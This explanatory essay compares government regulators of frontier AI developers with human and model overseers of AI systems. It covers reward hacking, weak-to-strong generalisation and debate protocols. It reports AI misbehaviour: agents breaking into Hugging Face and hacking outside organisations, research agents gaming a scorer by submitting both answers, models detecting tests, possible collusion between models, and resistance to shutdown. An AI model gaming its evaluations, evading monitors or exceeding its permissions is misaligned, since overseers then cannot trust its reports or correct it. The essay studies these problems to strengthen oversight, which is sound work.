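# Overseers who know less than those they oversee: AI regulators and human supervisors of models compared

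## What is a weak overseer, and where does AI have one?

An overseer has to judge another party's conduct and correct it when it goes wrong. A weak overseer knows less, or can do less, than the party it oversees. Weak oversight is common outside AI. For example, shareholders elect the boards of companies they could not run, and aviation inspectors approve aircraft they could not design. AI has added two cases. Governments have begun to oversee frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable AI models, and their staff understand the models much better than government officials do. Inside the companies, human reviewers and smaller, trusted AI models oversee models that can outdo them at the work under review.

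An official overseeing a new AI model might receive a safety case from its developer, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) sketches what one might contain. The developer argues that the model has less than a one-in-ten-million chance per year of causing an event that kills a thousand people or more, because it could not do such harm even if it tried. The developer lists the capabilities that would make the harm possible and attaches test results, the scripts that produced them, reports from outsiders who attacked the model, and a forecast of how far users might improve it after release. The official can follow all of this but cannot easily tell whether the testers got the model's best performance out of it, or whether a test that nobody ran would have given a different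 result. Other industries have used safety cases for decades, and critics there complain that they give false assurance because they are so hard to review well.

A developer might pay a programmer to judge which of a model's two fixes for a bug in a payments program is better. Each fix is a few hundred lines of code with a page of confident explanation. The programmer could run the tests, but the model wrote some of them too. One fix would let an attacker in through a flaw that a good security engineer might find in a day. The programmer has twenty minutes, so he picks the answer that reads better.

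### The principal-agent problem and three gaps

Economists would treat both cases as examples of the principal-agent problem, which is the difficulty of getting someone with different aims and better information to act on your behalf. A car owner (the principal) who cannot tell a worn brake disc from a sound one pays for whatever the garage (the agent) recommends. The textbook remedy is to pay for results, which works if she can see them easily and soon enough. Otherwise she has to reward something she can see, such as a tidy invoice or the old part in a bag, and the garage has a reason to get good at providing those.

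Oversight can matter even when the overseer and the overseen have the same aims. The blogger yondonfu points out in *Supervising unreliable experts* that every expert makes mistakes, and that firms have long caught them through reporting lines, peer review and staged attacks on a plan, with managers who know less than their staff. An honest developer who builds a test badly still needs someone else to notice the flaw.

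"Knowing less" covers three different conditions, though, and they call for different cures.

The simplest gap is missing information, where the facts exist but the stronger party has withheld them from the overseer or not yet passed them on. In July 2026, agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's rapporteur for the EU's AI Act, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. Law can do much to narrow this gap through duties to report, rights to request information and penalties for lying.

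An overseer can be weak because it lacks the expertise to understand the information it has. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), oversight of AI is currently mostly retrospective, and regulators work from information and analysis supplied by the firms they regulate. Few people can interpret that material, so review may become a check of formal compliance. A right to more documents does not help a regulator that lacks expertise, and may overwhelm it. The regulator needs specialists, and must compete for them with the companies it oversees. In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills argues for public supervisors with broad access and wide discretion, but he lists the stark differences in expertise and pay among the risks of his proposal.

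An overseer is missing capability when no amount of study would be enough in the time available. Even with every file and a course in computer security, the programmer may still face a model that writes code faster than he can read it and finds attacks he would never think of. *LLM Wardens* (2026), a study of AI assistants that warn users against manipulation by other AI systems, describes people struggling with both the volume of model output and the complexity of the tasks. Disclosure and training are not enough in this case, so the overseer needs a procedure that turns a hard judgement into an easier one, or must limit what the stronger party may do.

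There is some reason to doubt that an overseer's weakness alone determines how well oversight works. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) ranked a set of governance regimes by how far the technology outstrips its overseers, looked for signs of strain in each, and found only a loose relationship between the two. The US Food and Drug Administration showed the least strain, though it handles more complex technology than the courts that use software to help with sentencing. Sentencing had the smallest gap in the sample but was as strained as the EU's AI Act. The paper credits the drug regulator's statutory authority, its power of recall and its decades of institutional learning. It also notes that a comparison this small cannot separate the effect of good institutions from the effect of a small gap.

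### How a rater's mistake becomes a model's habit

The programmer's bad choice does more damage than a wrong mark on an exam, because developers use such choices to train the model, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

A developer starts with a model that has already learned from a great mass of text and can produce good and bad answers to the same question. Raters compare pairs of those answers. From the comparisons the developer fits a second model, the reward model, which assigns each answer a number *r*. The numbers have to reproduce the raters' choices, usually by this rule:

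P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that leads by two points wins about 88% of the time. The developer then adjusts the original model over many rounds to favour answers with high scores, commonly with a penalty for straying too far from its earlier behaviour. In some versions, an AI model replaces the human rater and compares answers by following written instructions. This is cheaper, but the AI model may also be a weak judge.

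The score can be written as true quality plus error, *r = q + e*. Random errors mostly average out over thousands of comparisons, but systematic errors remain. If raters on average give an extra point for a confident tone, that tone is worth a point in every answer the model gives in training. Sounding confident is often much easier than improving quality by a point, so training drives the model towards it. The result is reward hacking, where a model earns high reward by exploiting errors in how people or programs score it instead of doing the task well.

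In an early example, OpenAI's *Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to learn to grasp objects while human evaluators watched through a camera. It learned to put its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to grasp it. This doesn't require any intention to deceive, because training strengthened whatever the evaluators approved of, and they approved of what looked like a grasp.

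More training does not fix this and can make it worse. A reward model that ranks ordinary answers fairly well has to score increasingly strange ones as training goes on, including kinds that no rater ever saw, and its errors on those are unpredictable. A more capable model also has more ways to find these errors. So a weak overseer whose verdicts feed back into training both misses faults and trains the model to produce them.

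### Scalable oversight, and what a judgement costs

Scalable oversight is the research field that studies methods meant to let people, or weaker models, supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully check. The name comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, who now heads the developer Anthropic, and colleagues. One of their examples was a cleaning robot that should throw away a stray sweet wrapper but set aside a stray phone. Its owner can tell the two apart, but she cannot practically inspect every object the robot picks up.

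The 2016 definition was about scarce human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) summarises it as the effective use of limited human oversight in training. By 2022 the emphasis had shifted, and Bowman and colleagues defined the problem as supervising systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Later writers have read this newer definition back into the 2016 paper. *The Oversight Game* (2025), for example, credits that paper with asking how to supervise systems whose capabilities exceed what human evaluators can assess.

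Some people still defend the older emphasis on reviewers' limited time, and there is a good case for it. In the situation they consider central, people could eventually assess any single action a model takes, but the model takes far too many for people to assess them all that thoroughly. Suppose AI agents submit 90,000 changes to a company's code in a week, and fifty reviewers have thirty hours each to check them. Each change gets one minute. Given a day, a reviewer might find a flaw in the payments program that they would miss in a minute.

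Seen this way, a method of oversight succeeds if it produces a more reliable verdict for the same money, or an equally reliable one for less. It need not help anyone understand what humans previously could not. The reviewer only has to know how good the given answer is, not what the best possible answer would be. If large models learn more from each rating, a developer might do better to collect far fewer ratings and put much more work into each. Speed also matters, since an agent may sit idle until somebody approves its next step.

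But some actions might be so subtle that checking them would use up the whole project's budget, which would make them impossible to check in practice. How soon that matters depends on how far models pull ahead of their reviewers. If models are only somewhat better, a dangerous action could well get past a one-minute review but would be unlikely to get past scrutiny by an entire company. However, the stretches of work that need review are getting longer. The British minister for AI, Narayan (2026), told Parliament in *Artificial intelligence update* that the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most of the newest models were well ahead of that trend. In the incidents he described from the summer, agents had worked for hours or days with little or no human involvement.

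Researchers have proposed several remedies. The best known is debate, in which two strong models argue before a weaker judge. However, *Comprehension Audits* (October 2026) found no documented case of a frontier developer using such protocols in production. It also identified no literature on scaling human review to large volumes of AI output.

### The public bodies that oversee frontier developers

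Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union have set up offices that examine frontier models. These offices differ greatly in what they may demand.

In Washington, the job belongs to a small division of the Commerce Department, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, it had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its findings. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, gives the National Security Agency a larger role. The agency's director decides which models cross a classified threshold of skill at cyber operations. Under a voluntary scheme, the government then asks participating developers to hand over those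 models for up to 30 days before trusted partners get them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the same official sets the standard and decides who meets it, and that no outsider is in a position to catch a mistake. The White House finalised a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. Some states have gone further and passed their own laws.

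Britain has more expertise but no more legal force. The government founded the AI Security Institute in November 2023, and it has over a hundred technical staff, many with experience at leading AI companies. It has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release. But it depends on developers' goodwill because it cannot compel a company to show it a model, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (2026). It also cannot hold a model back. In a House of Lords exchange that appears in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, a peer said that the institute had found ways round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos before their launch, and that Anthropic had released the model anyway. The minister confirmed that the institute had tested both. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the House of Commons Business,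 Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, said that British policy lacked, among other things, statutory powers for model access, independent verification of safety claims and a power to stop.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against the makers of general-purpose models through its AI Office. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) sets out the office's powers. Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information. If these fall short, or if its panel of independent scientists raises an alert, Article 92 lets the office evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, with access that can extend to source code. Article 93 covers remedies, up to withdrawing a model from the European market, and fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Officials may also interview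 a company's staff during an investigation, according to *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (McNeil, 2026). The Commission says it prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues", but *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates the first official requests to 24 August, about three weeks after its enforcement powers began.

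The office that holds these powers is small. Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*, reports a Commission official's count of 145 staff, including 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The European Commission's web page *European AI Office* gives an older figure of more than 125. The Commission has proposed 38 more posts, subject to the 2027 budget. Pisonero Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, reports a parliamentary reply in which Commissioner Henna Virkkunen put the safety unit at over 40 people and said most had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit is a respectable size for reading safety reports but very small for testing the models of every large developer in the world.

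The Act may also not cover the summer's incidents. The Hugging Face break-in began during a test, and the Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, according to a New York Times report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The Commission is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic anyway over agents that hacked outside organisations. *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers a model that has escaped its testing environment.

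## How far are the two problems alike?

Regulators of developers and supervisors of models are both weak overseers, but what they can do about it differs a great deal.

| | A regulator overseeing a developer | A person or trusted model overseeing an AI model |
|---|---|---|
| What the overseer can see | Documents, test results and interviews, mostly from the developer itself | Every output, plus internal states that are hard to interpret |
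| What it can reward or punish | Profits, licences, reputations and careers | A score in training, which changes the model itself |
| How often the encounter repeats | A few major models a year from a few companies | Thousands or millions of times, including exact repeats |
| Who else is watching | Employees, rivals, customers, journalists and courts | Users, once the model is on sale; before that, often only other models |
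| Collusion and persuasion | Lobbying, job offers, a hand in writing the rules | Persuasive answers, and possibly coordination between models |

### What the overseer can see

A developer can record every word its model produces and inspect the model's internal states, the long lists of numbers it computes on the way to an answer. But a regulator sees only the part of a company's conduct that somebody wrote down or is willing to talk about, and the company chooses much of what reaches the regulator.

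The fuller view is harder to use, though. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) points out that an overseer has to understand what an AI agent is doing as well as observe it. Rost (2026) notes in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that current methods for reading internal states pick out individual features of a model without explaining its decisions. An official, by contrast, can ask an engineer and a colleague separately why the company dropped a test, then compare their answers. Both know that they could lose their jobs, or worse, for lying. A developer can also ask a model to explain an answer, but the same training shaped both the answer and the explanation.

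The official also has a fair idea of what the company wants, which is to sell its product, please its investors and launch before its rivals, so she can guess which parts of a safety case are likely to be too optimistic. Standard economic models of delegation assume that the principal knows the agent's bias and can allow for it, as a saver allows for an adviser's commission. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) call that assumption unrealistic for AI systems, whose aims and abilities are both uncertain. They prove that trusting an agent with every possible decision is rational only if its values are almost exactly one's own. Delegating one kind of decision can be rational even if the agent is much less aligned, provided that it is competent enough.

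### Fines for companies, scores for models

A fine works because a company would rather keep the money. It changes which actions are profitable without changing the company's aims. Regulators can also withdraw licences, courts can award damages, and executives can lose their jobs or, for some offences, go to prison.

Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that little of this carries over to AI agents. The law of agency grew up around human beings and the organisations they run. It controls them with incentives before the work, monitoring during it and penalties afterwards, and Kolt sees trouble at each stage:

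- **Incentives.** An AI agent does not by default value money, so a share of the profits gives it no reason to behave. Incentives may also address the wrong fault. A dishonest chief executive lacks loyalty, whereas a customer-service agent that misstates an unfamiliar refund policy lacks competence.
- **Monitoring.** Agents may work too fast, on too large a scale and in too unintuitive a way for people to follow. Relying on people to check a system bought to outperform people also defeats much of its purpose.
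- **Penalties.** Fines, prison and disgrace do not deter something that cares about none of them. Switching the agent off may be very costly if a business depends on it, or the agent may be able to resist.

Kolt expects that trying to build the missing motives into agents would backfire. An agent that valued its own money would have a conflict of interest with its owner, and one that valued its freedom would have a reason to resist being switched off. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that emergency off switches and rollbacks might not help when an agent takes consequential actions that nobody can reverse.

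Kolt's case is persuasive for an agent already at work under ordinary law. It is weaker for a model still in training, because the developer can directly alter the model's dispositions with training scores, which are easy to give. Parliament has no comparable way to stop a board of directors from wanting to launch early. But a training score based on a bad judgement can lead to reward hacking, whereas a fine based on one wastes money and causes resentment without directly changing the company's dispositions.

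The law can also penalize the people behind an agent, as it already does with corporations, which can't be imprisoned. *Inherent and emergent liability issues* describes one way to do this, negligent supervision, under which someone who fails to oversee an agent can be liable for the harm it does. That gives a company a reason to supervise its models well, even if the threat of a lawsuit has no effect on the models themselves.

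### Running the same model again

Suppose a model reveals a customer's password once in every thousand attempts at some task. Its developer can run the task 3,000 times and have a 95% chance of seeing at least one leak. The developer can then change a single word of the request to find out what triggers the leak, retrain the model, and repeat the whole test on the new version. But an official who suspects that a company rushed its safety testing cannot rerun the events to see what the company does a second time. She has to investigate what happened the one time, after the people involved have talked to their lawyers.

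These experiments are informative only if the model behaves in tests as it would in use, and some models can distinguish the two. Even so, being able to repeat experiments easily is probably the biggest practical advantage that a model's overseer has over a company's.

Retraining offers a further possibility, which is that a weak overseer might end up with a model that does the task better than the overseer's own verdicts would suggest. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this at OpenAI by letting a small model stand in for the human and a large one for a future superhuman system. They first trained the small model on correct answers, and had it label fresh examples, mistakes included. They then trained the large model on those flawed labels alone. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could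 do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the share of the gap that the large model, the "student", recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the ceiling is 90% and the student reaches 75%. The student has then recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

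The students did better than that. On a collection of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 with a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2 typically recovered around half of the gap. The figure rose to nearly 80% when Burns and colleagues added a training term that favoured confident predictions, which let the student keep its own answer when a label was doubtful. Their explanation is that a strong model already has a good deal of knowledge about, say, whether code follows its instructions, so the labels have to draw this knowledge out, which is easier than teaching it.

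The method worked badly on the task closest to everyday practice, predicting which of two chatbot answers people will prefer, which is the reward model's job in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why the real problem may be harder than their experiment. First, future models will probably represent human behavior very well, so a model trained on human verdicts might learn to predict those verdicts instead of the truth. GPT-4 may have had no such ready representation of a small model's mistakes. Second, GPT-4's training text contained many examples of people doing these tasks well, whereas no text shows superhuman performance.

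Later work has made that first worry more precise. According to *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), a student inherits those of its supervisor's errors that it can represent and may filter out the rest, so the most accurate supervisor is not always the best one for a given student. If the result extends to human raters, a language model would likely inherit their taste for confident prose, because it can represent that kind of error easily.

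Researchers also disagree about why students overtake their supervisors. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists several explanations from earlier work, including the student's greater capacity, training penalties that discourage it from fitting every label, and stopping training before it has learned all the errors in the labels. Without an agreed explanation, it is hard to predict where the effect will fail. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports that weakly supervised students still lag behind those trained on true answers, and that wrong labels given with high confidence can do severe damage when the new data differ from the old.

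In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues at Anthropic gave the problem to AI agents. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning existing methods on a chat-preference task with two small models, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing their findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. Their work took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000. One of their more successful methods searched the student's internal states for a pattern that tracked the truth, and gave more weight to labels that agreed with it. The research involved copying models, retraining them, inspecting their internal states and rewarding them for free, none of which a regulator could do to a company.

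However, when Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' top ideas in Anthropic's production training system, with the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect a fault in how they drew out the model's preferences and do not regard the idea as refuted. The agents had also cheated in ways that none of the researchers predicted. For example, agents submitted both possible answers to each of the five test questions they were least sure of, and learned the correct label by seeing which answer raised their score. Limiting submissions stopped such tricks only when the limit was around ten across hundreds of hours. Unlimited scoring helps the overseer to experiment, but it gives the stronger party just as many attempts at finding the overseer's mistakes.

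Weak-to-strong generalisation has no clear counterpart in regulation. The nearest thing is a company that sees what the regulator meant by a clumsy rule and does that instead. Some companies do this, out of conscience or fear of a stricter rule. But a regulator cannot train a company to do it with thousands of examples, and a company that notices a mistake in the rule may profit from exploiting it. If officials wrote a vague standard and hoped the developer would use its greater knowledge to fill it in correctly, they would be relying on goodwill.

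### Police patrols and fire alarms

Regulators have advantages of their own, most of which involve other people. In *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, McCubbins and Schwartz (1984) asked why the US Congress seemed to pay so little attention to the agencies it had created. They distinguished police-patrol oversight from fire-alarm oversight. In police-patrol oversight, Congress looks for problems itself by reading documents, commissioning studies, sending observers and holding hearings. An MIT OpenCourseWare lecture on the article summarises this work as centralised, active, direct and costly. In fire-alarm oversight, Congress sets up rules and channels that let citizens and interest groups watch the agency and complain. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that apparent neglect was often a sensible preference for fire alarms.

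That preference makes even more sense for an overseer short of expertise. A patrol finds only what the officer can recognize, while an alarm draws on the knowledge of whoever raises it. A developer's employee may know that a test result is misleading when no official could have worked it out, and a rival's engineers can find the flaw in a boastful technical report. Even the company blog post from which the EU complained of learning about the Hugging Face break-in worked as an alarm, though not one the EU had set up.

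Alarms work only if there is a way to report problems. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a database of harmful events involving medical devices, which gives it information from sources other than the manufacturer. According to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, Britain had no effective system for reporting AI incidents in early 2026. If a developer refused to show a model to the AI Security Institute before release, no one had to tell Parliament or the public. By then, California had passed the first mandatory incident-reporting rules for frontier models.

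An overseer also has to judge which alarms to believe, because a rival has reason to exaggerate and an interest group may have its own aims. *Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a long dispute over whether legislators can control officials who know more than they do. Some scholars assume that the experts will systematically mislead legislators, so that delegating a decision amounts to giving it up. Others point to how much oversight legislators carry out and assume that it is enough. Control depends largely on whether the overseer can learn anything reliable from the people who report to it.

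Fewer bystanders see what models do. When an agent writes code inside a company, no customer, journalist or competitor is watching. Someone harmed by a hidden flaw in that code may notice only that money is missing, months later, and not know that a model was involved. Developers therefore rely mostly on patrols, and increasingly use other models to carry them out. Kolt calls this direction promising but potentially perilous. AI monitors can keep up with the speed and volume of the work, but they can fail in the same ways as the agents they monitor, and if people trust a monitoring system too much, its failure could do more damage.

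### Winning over the overseer

A developer can offer officials things they value, such as a future job, useful information, or help drafting the rules. Critics of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models complained that industry had better access to the drafting than civil society did. Over time, such ties can lead to regulatory capture, in which the regulator serves the interests of those it oversees.

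A model cannot offer a rater a job, but it can be persuasive, and training on approval tends to make it more persuasive. Models may also coordinate. Kolt gives the example of agents working for competing online shops that learn to set prices together at their customers' expense. Copies of one model are especially unreliable for checking each other, since they share training and probably many blind spots. Rival developers share an interest in light regulation, but they also compete for the same customers, which gives each a reason to expose the others. A developer who wants models to check one another has to create that opposition deliberately.

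### When disclosure stops helping

Rost thinks that the familiar theory of oversight fails once the gap between overseer and overseen becomes one of capability. *Cognitive Comparability* argues that political theory has always assumed that those who govern and those they govern have roughly equal mental abilities. A legislature can hand power to a central bank because it can watch the bank, assess its record and take the power back. Principal-agent theory similarly treats ignorance as a problem of disclosure, assuming that a principal who has the facts can understand them. That assumption may not hold if the agent is far more capable, and the gap will widen as the agent improves while the principal stays much the same.

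In *From Disclosure*, Rost compares six governance regimes and looks for early signs of this in each. He asks whether the regime is legitimate, whether anyone can hold it to account, whether overseers can correct or halt the AI system, whether the people affected can contest decisions, whether power sits at the right level of government, and whether the regime would survive stress. He grades each answer as strong, adequate, strained or failing. He also identifies the main reason the overseers lack information.

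| Arrangement | What keeps overseers in the dark | Does disclosure cure it? | Strained or failing grades, out of six |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentencing software in US courts | Trade secrets | Yes | 3 |
| FDA review of medical devices that use AI | Sheer numbers: over 1,250 devices | Partly | 1 |
| EU AI Act | Standards bodies turn terms such as "fairness" into technical specifications | Partly | 3 |
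| Nuclear inspection, as a model for AI | AI has nothing to count or measure as inspectors count centrifuges | No | Not in the ranking |
| UK AI Security Institute | Models detect tests and adjust their behaviour | No | 4 |
| Developers' voluntary commitments | Developers set, run and interpret their own checks | No | 6 |

The two ends of the table illustrate Rost's point. COMPAS, the best-known sentencing program, is a simple statistical model that predicts reoffending about as well as untrained volunteers do. If the vendor agreed to release the details, anyone with statistical training could check it for a court. An evaluator with full access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that training sets) and training records might still be unable to say how the model will behave in use. The nuclear case explains part of the difference. An inspector can count centrifuges without being able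 to build one, but a test that finds no dangerous capability in a model does not prove that the model lacks it.

Rost acknowledges the weaknesses of this evidence. He assigned all the grades himself, using a framework he had also devised, and he marks three of them, two for the EU and one for the voluntary commitments, as borderline. The trend towards more strain at the frontier also depends heavily on the voluntary commitments. Without them the counts are 3, 1, 3 and 4, which he concedes would not support even a hypothesis. He offers his patterns for other analysts to test.

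Another problem with using the table against the analogy is that its bottom rows describe different troubles. The British row concerns models that behave differently under test, which no statute can fix. The voluntary commitments lack an outside overseer, but a statute could supply one, and Rost himself thinks mandatory regulation could provide the missing power of correction.

Rost also finds that some kinds of control need little understanding. A regulator can order a company to shut a system down without knowing how it works inside. The FDA can recall AI devices, and it also lets a manufacturer specify in advance how it may change a device. Changes within those limits need no new approval, but any others require a new review. Rost credits the recall power and this arrangement for the agency's strong grade on correction, though he expects the arrangement to stop working for a system that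 can game the limits.

### A developer is made of people

The best reply to Rost, at least for regulators, is that a developer is an organisation of human beings, not a superhuman mind. Its staff write emails, disagree in meetings, change jobs and can explain their work to an intelligent outsider. Officials who cannot follow that work today mostly lack the files, the specialists or the time, and law and money can supply much of each.

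Part of Rost's own argument supports this. He draws on philosophers who argue that a layperson can reasonably trust an expert because experts have peers. Outsiders can compare the expert with rivals, find out what other experts think, and check how earlier claims turned out and who is paying. Rost argues that a frontier model has no such peers, but the engineers who build it do. Their peers work in competing companies and universities, and some are former colleagues who now work for governments. A regulator can consult all of them.

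Capability is still only part of the gap between people and models. The programmer comparing two bug fixes mainly lacked time and training. In cases like his, the two problems are similar, and a procedure that saves an official time may also save a reviewer time. The problems become less alike as models produce work that people couldn't check even with unlimited time.

That would eventually weaken the reply about developers as well. Wen and colleagues say that they can still understand what their agents come up with, and that checking it takes them far less time than inventing it would have. They expect such agents to produce ideas that are harder to verify if trained only for results. An official could still question the staff of a company that trained its agents this way, but she would learn only what the staff had understood.

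## Does a debate between two stronger parties help a weaker judge?

The programmer with two bug fixes and twenty minutes could ask a second model, as capable as the first, to look for flaws in them. But the second model might also be wrong, or might win his approval by inventing a flaw. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed making the two models opponents. Their procedure has four steps:

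1. Both models see the question, and each states an answer.
2. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
3. A weaker judge reads the exchange and picks the side that gave the most true and useful information.
4. The winner gains what the loser loses, and the developer trains both models to win more often.

After training, the developer can use a model's opening answer without holding a debate at all.

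*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a company's code. One model writes the change and the other criticises it. The critic claims that one function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The writer traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right. The critic disputes one step, which calls a library (a package of ready-made code), saying that the library doesn't behave as the writer says. The writer points to the library's documentation. The critic replies that the company's live system runs a different version from the documented one. A judge can settle that by looking up the version, without reading the rest of the change.

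A full review would have to consider every possible objection, but a debate follows only one, which the critic chooses because it expects to win there. Irving and colleagues want the judge to rule against a debater who drops a losing argument and starts another. They also want one exposed flaw to be enough for a debater to lose, even if the rest of the case stands.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one stronger party argues alone and answers the judge's questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept a language model's answer is already in roughly the position of a judge in consultancy. An official who reads a developer's safety case and questions its staff is in roughly the same position.

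### Why lying might be harder than catching a lie

The proposal rests on the hypothesis that lying in a debate is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a whole story consistent, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. Irving and colleagues tried this informally with a photograph that two players could see and a third person, the judge, could not. The honest player says that the photograph shows a cat, and that a certain small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The other claims that it shows a dog in a field and that the green is a blade of grass. But a blade of grass would continue above or below the rectangle, so the liar needs another lie. Eventually the two disagree about the colour of a single pixel, which the honest player can reveal to the judge. The researchers found it extremely difficult to lie in this game, though they left formal tests for later.

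In a formal test, the judge was a simple image-recognition program that had learned to identify handwritten digits from six pixels. With random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. Two players then took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The judge's accuracy rose to 88.9% when the second player had to name its false digit at the start, but only to 74.4% when that player could change its claim during the game.

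Irving and colleagues also proved a theorem about an idealised debate. Their judge is a program that can only do quick checks, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. Alone, it can answer only easy questions. If a model hands it a solution, it can also confirm answers that are hard to find but easy to check, such as a completed sudoku. With two opposing debaters and enough rounds, it can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE. This is the class of questions that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long it took, and computer scientists believe it to be far larger. In symbols, the first debater, Alice, wins if

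∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Alice can open with a statement x₀ such that, whatever her opponent Bob replies, she can respond with a statement x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts her answer to the question q.

For example, suppose the question is how many prime numbers there are below 2⁶⁰ (about a billion billion). Alice gives a total and a count for the lower half of the range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half in two, and Bob again picks the wrong part. After sixty rounds they disagree only about whether one particular number is prime, so the judge has to test just that number, after some addition and subtraction along the way.

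The proof gives the debaters unlimited computing power and assumes a judge who makes no mistakes. Irving and colleagues present it as an analogy, and worry that real judges tend to accept arguments whose conclusions they already believe and may not understand even a small last step in a technical dispute. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues against inferring from the theorem that people could supervise models on any PSPACE problem, because a theory of oversight has to put learning at its centre.

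### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

In the prime-counting game, Bob must identify which half of the range Alice has miscounted. With unlimited computing power, he can count the primes in each half. A real debater may know that the total is wrong without knowing where the error is.

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported on debates they ran between people, many about physics puzzles. A dishonest debater could often build an obfuscated argument, which is a long argument that both sides know to be wrong but in which neither can find the mistake. To make one, the debater picks a sub-claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and that has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the sub-claim supports the answer, then defends the sub-claim in the same way. After many rounds, the debater is either defending something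 true or has collected enough false assumptions to support almost anything.

If the honest debater can't locate the error in a long argument, it can say only that there must be one somewhere. A dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is sound. If one step in a thousand is bad, a judge who checks twenty at random has a 2% chance of finding it, so the judge will usually see twenty good steps whether or not the argument is sound.

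Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge could rely on arguments short enough to search, or robust enough to survive several mistakes. They believed that no such argument supports many important decisions. Long experience can justify an expert's confidence even if the expert can't write out a case that a layperson could check line by line.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues responded with prover-estimator debate, which lets the second debater admit uncertainty. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, without having to find the false one. Alice then chooses a sub-claim where she thinks his probability is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. They repeat this on that sub-claim until they reach something a human can judge. Alice gets a larger reward the further off Bob's probability was, provided she got the direction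 right.

Suppose Alice's claim needs ten sub-claims to be true, and exactly one is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Whichever one Alice picks is probably true, so Bob is off by only ten percentage points and she earns little. Taken together, though, Bob's estimates imply that the whole claim is false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Bob can do about this well on average against any dishonest prover, using computing power comparable to the prover's.

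The drawback is that some honest arguments lose as well. If a true claim depends on ten sub-claims, Bob can defeat it by casting a little doubt on each. The guarantee for honest provers therefore covers only stable arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε. When a claim needs all ten of its sub-claims, ρ is 10. If two thirds of published studies support a drug, the claim that most of them do has a ρ of only 4, whether there are thirty studies or three thousand. The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem wrong, and a July 2026 revision corrected this.

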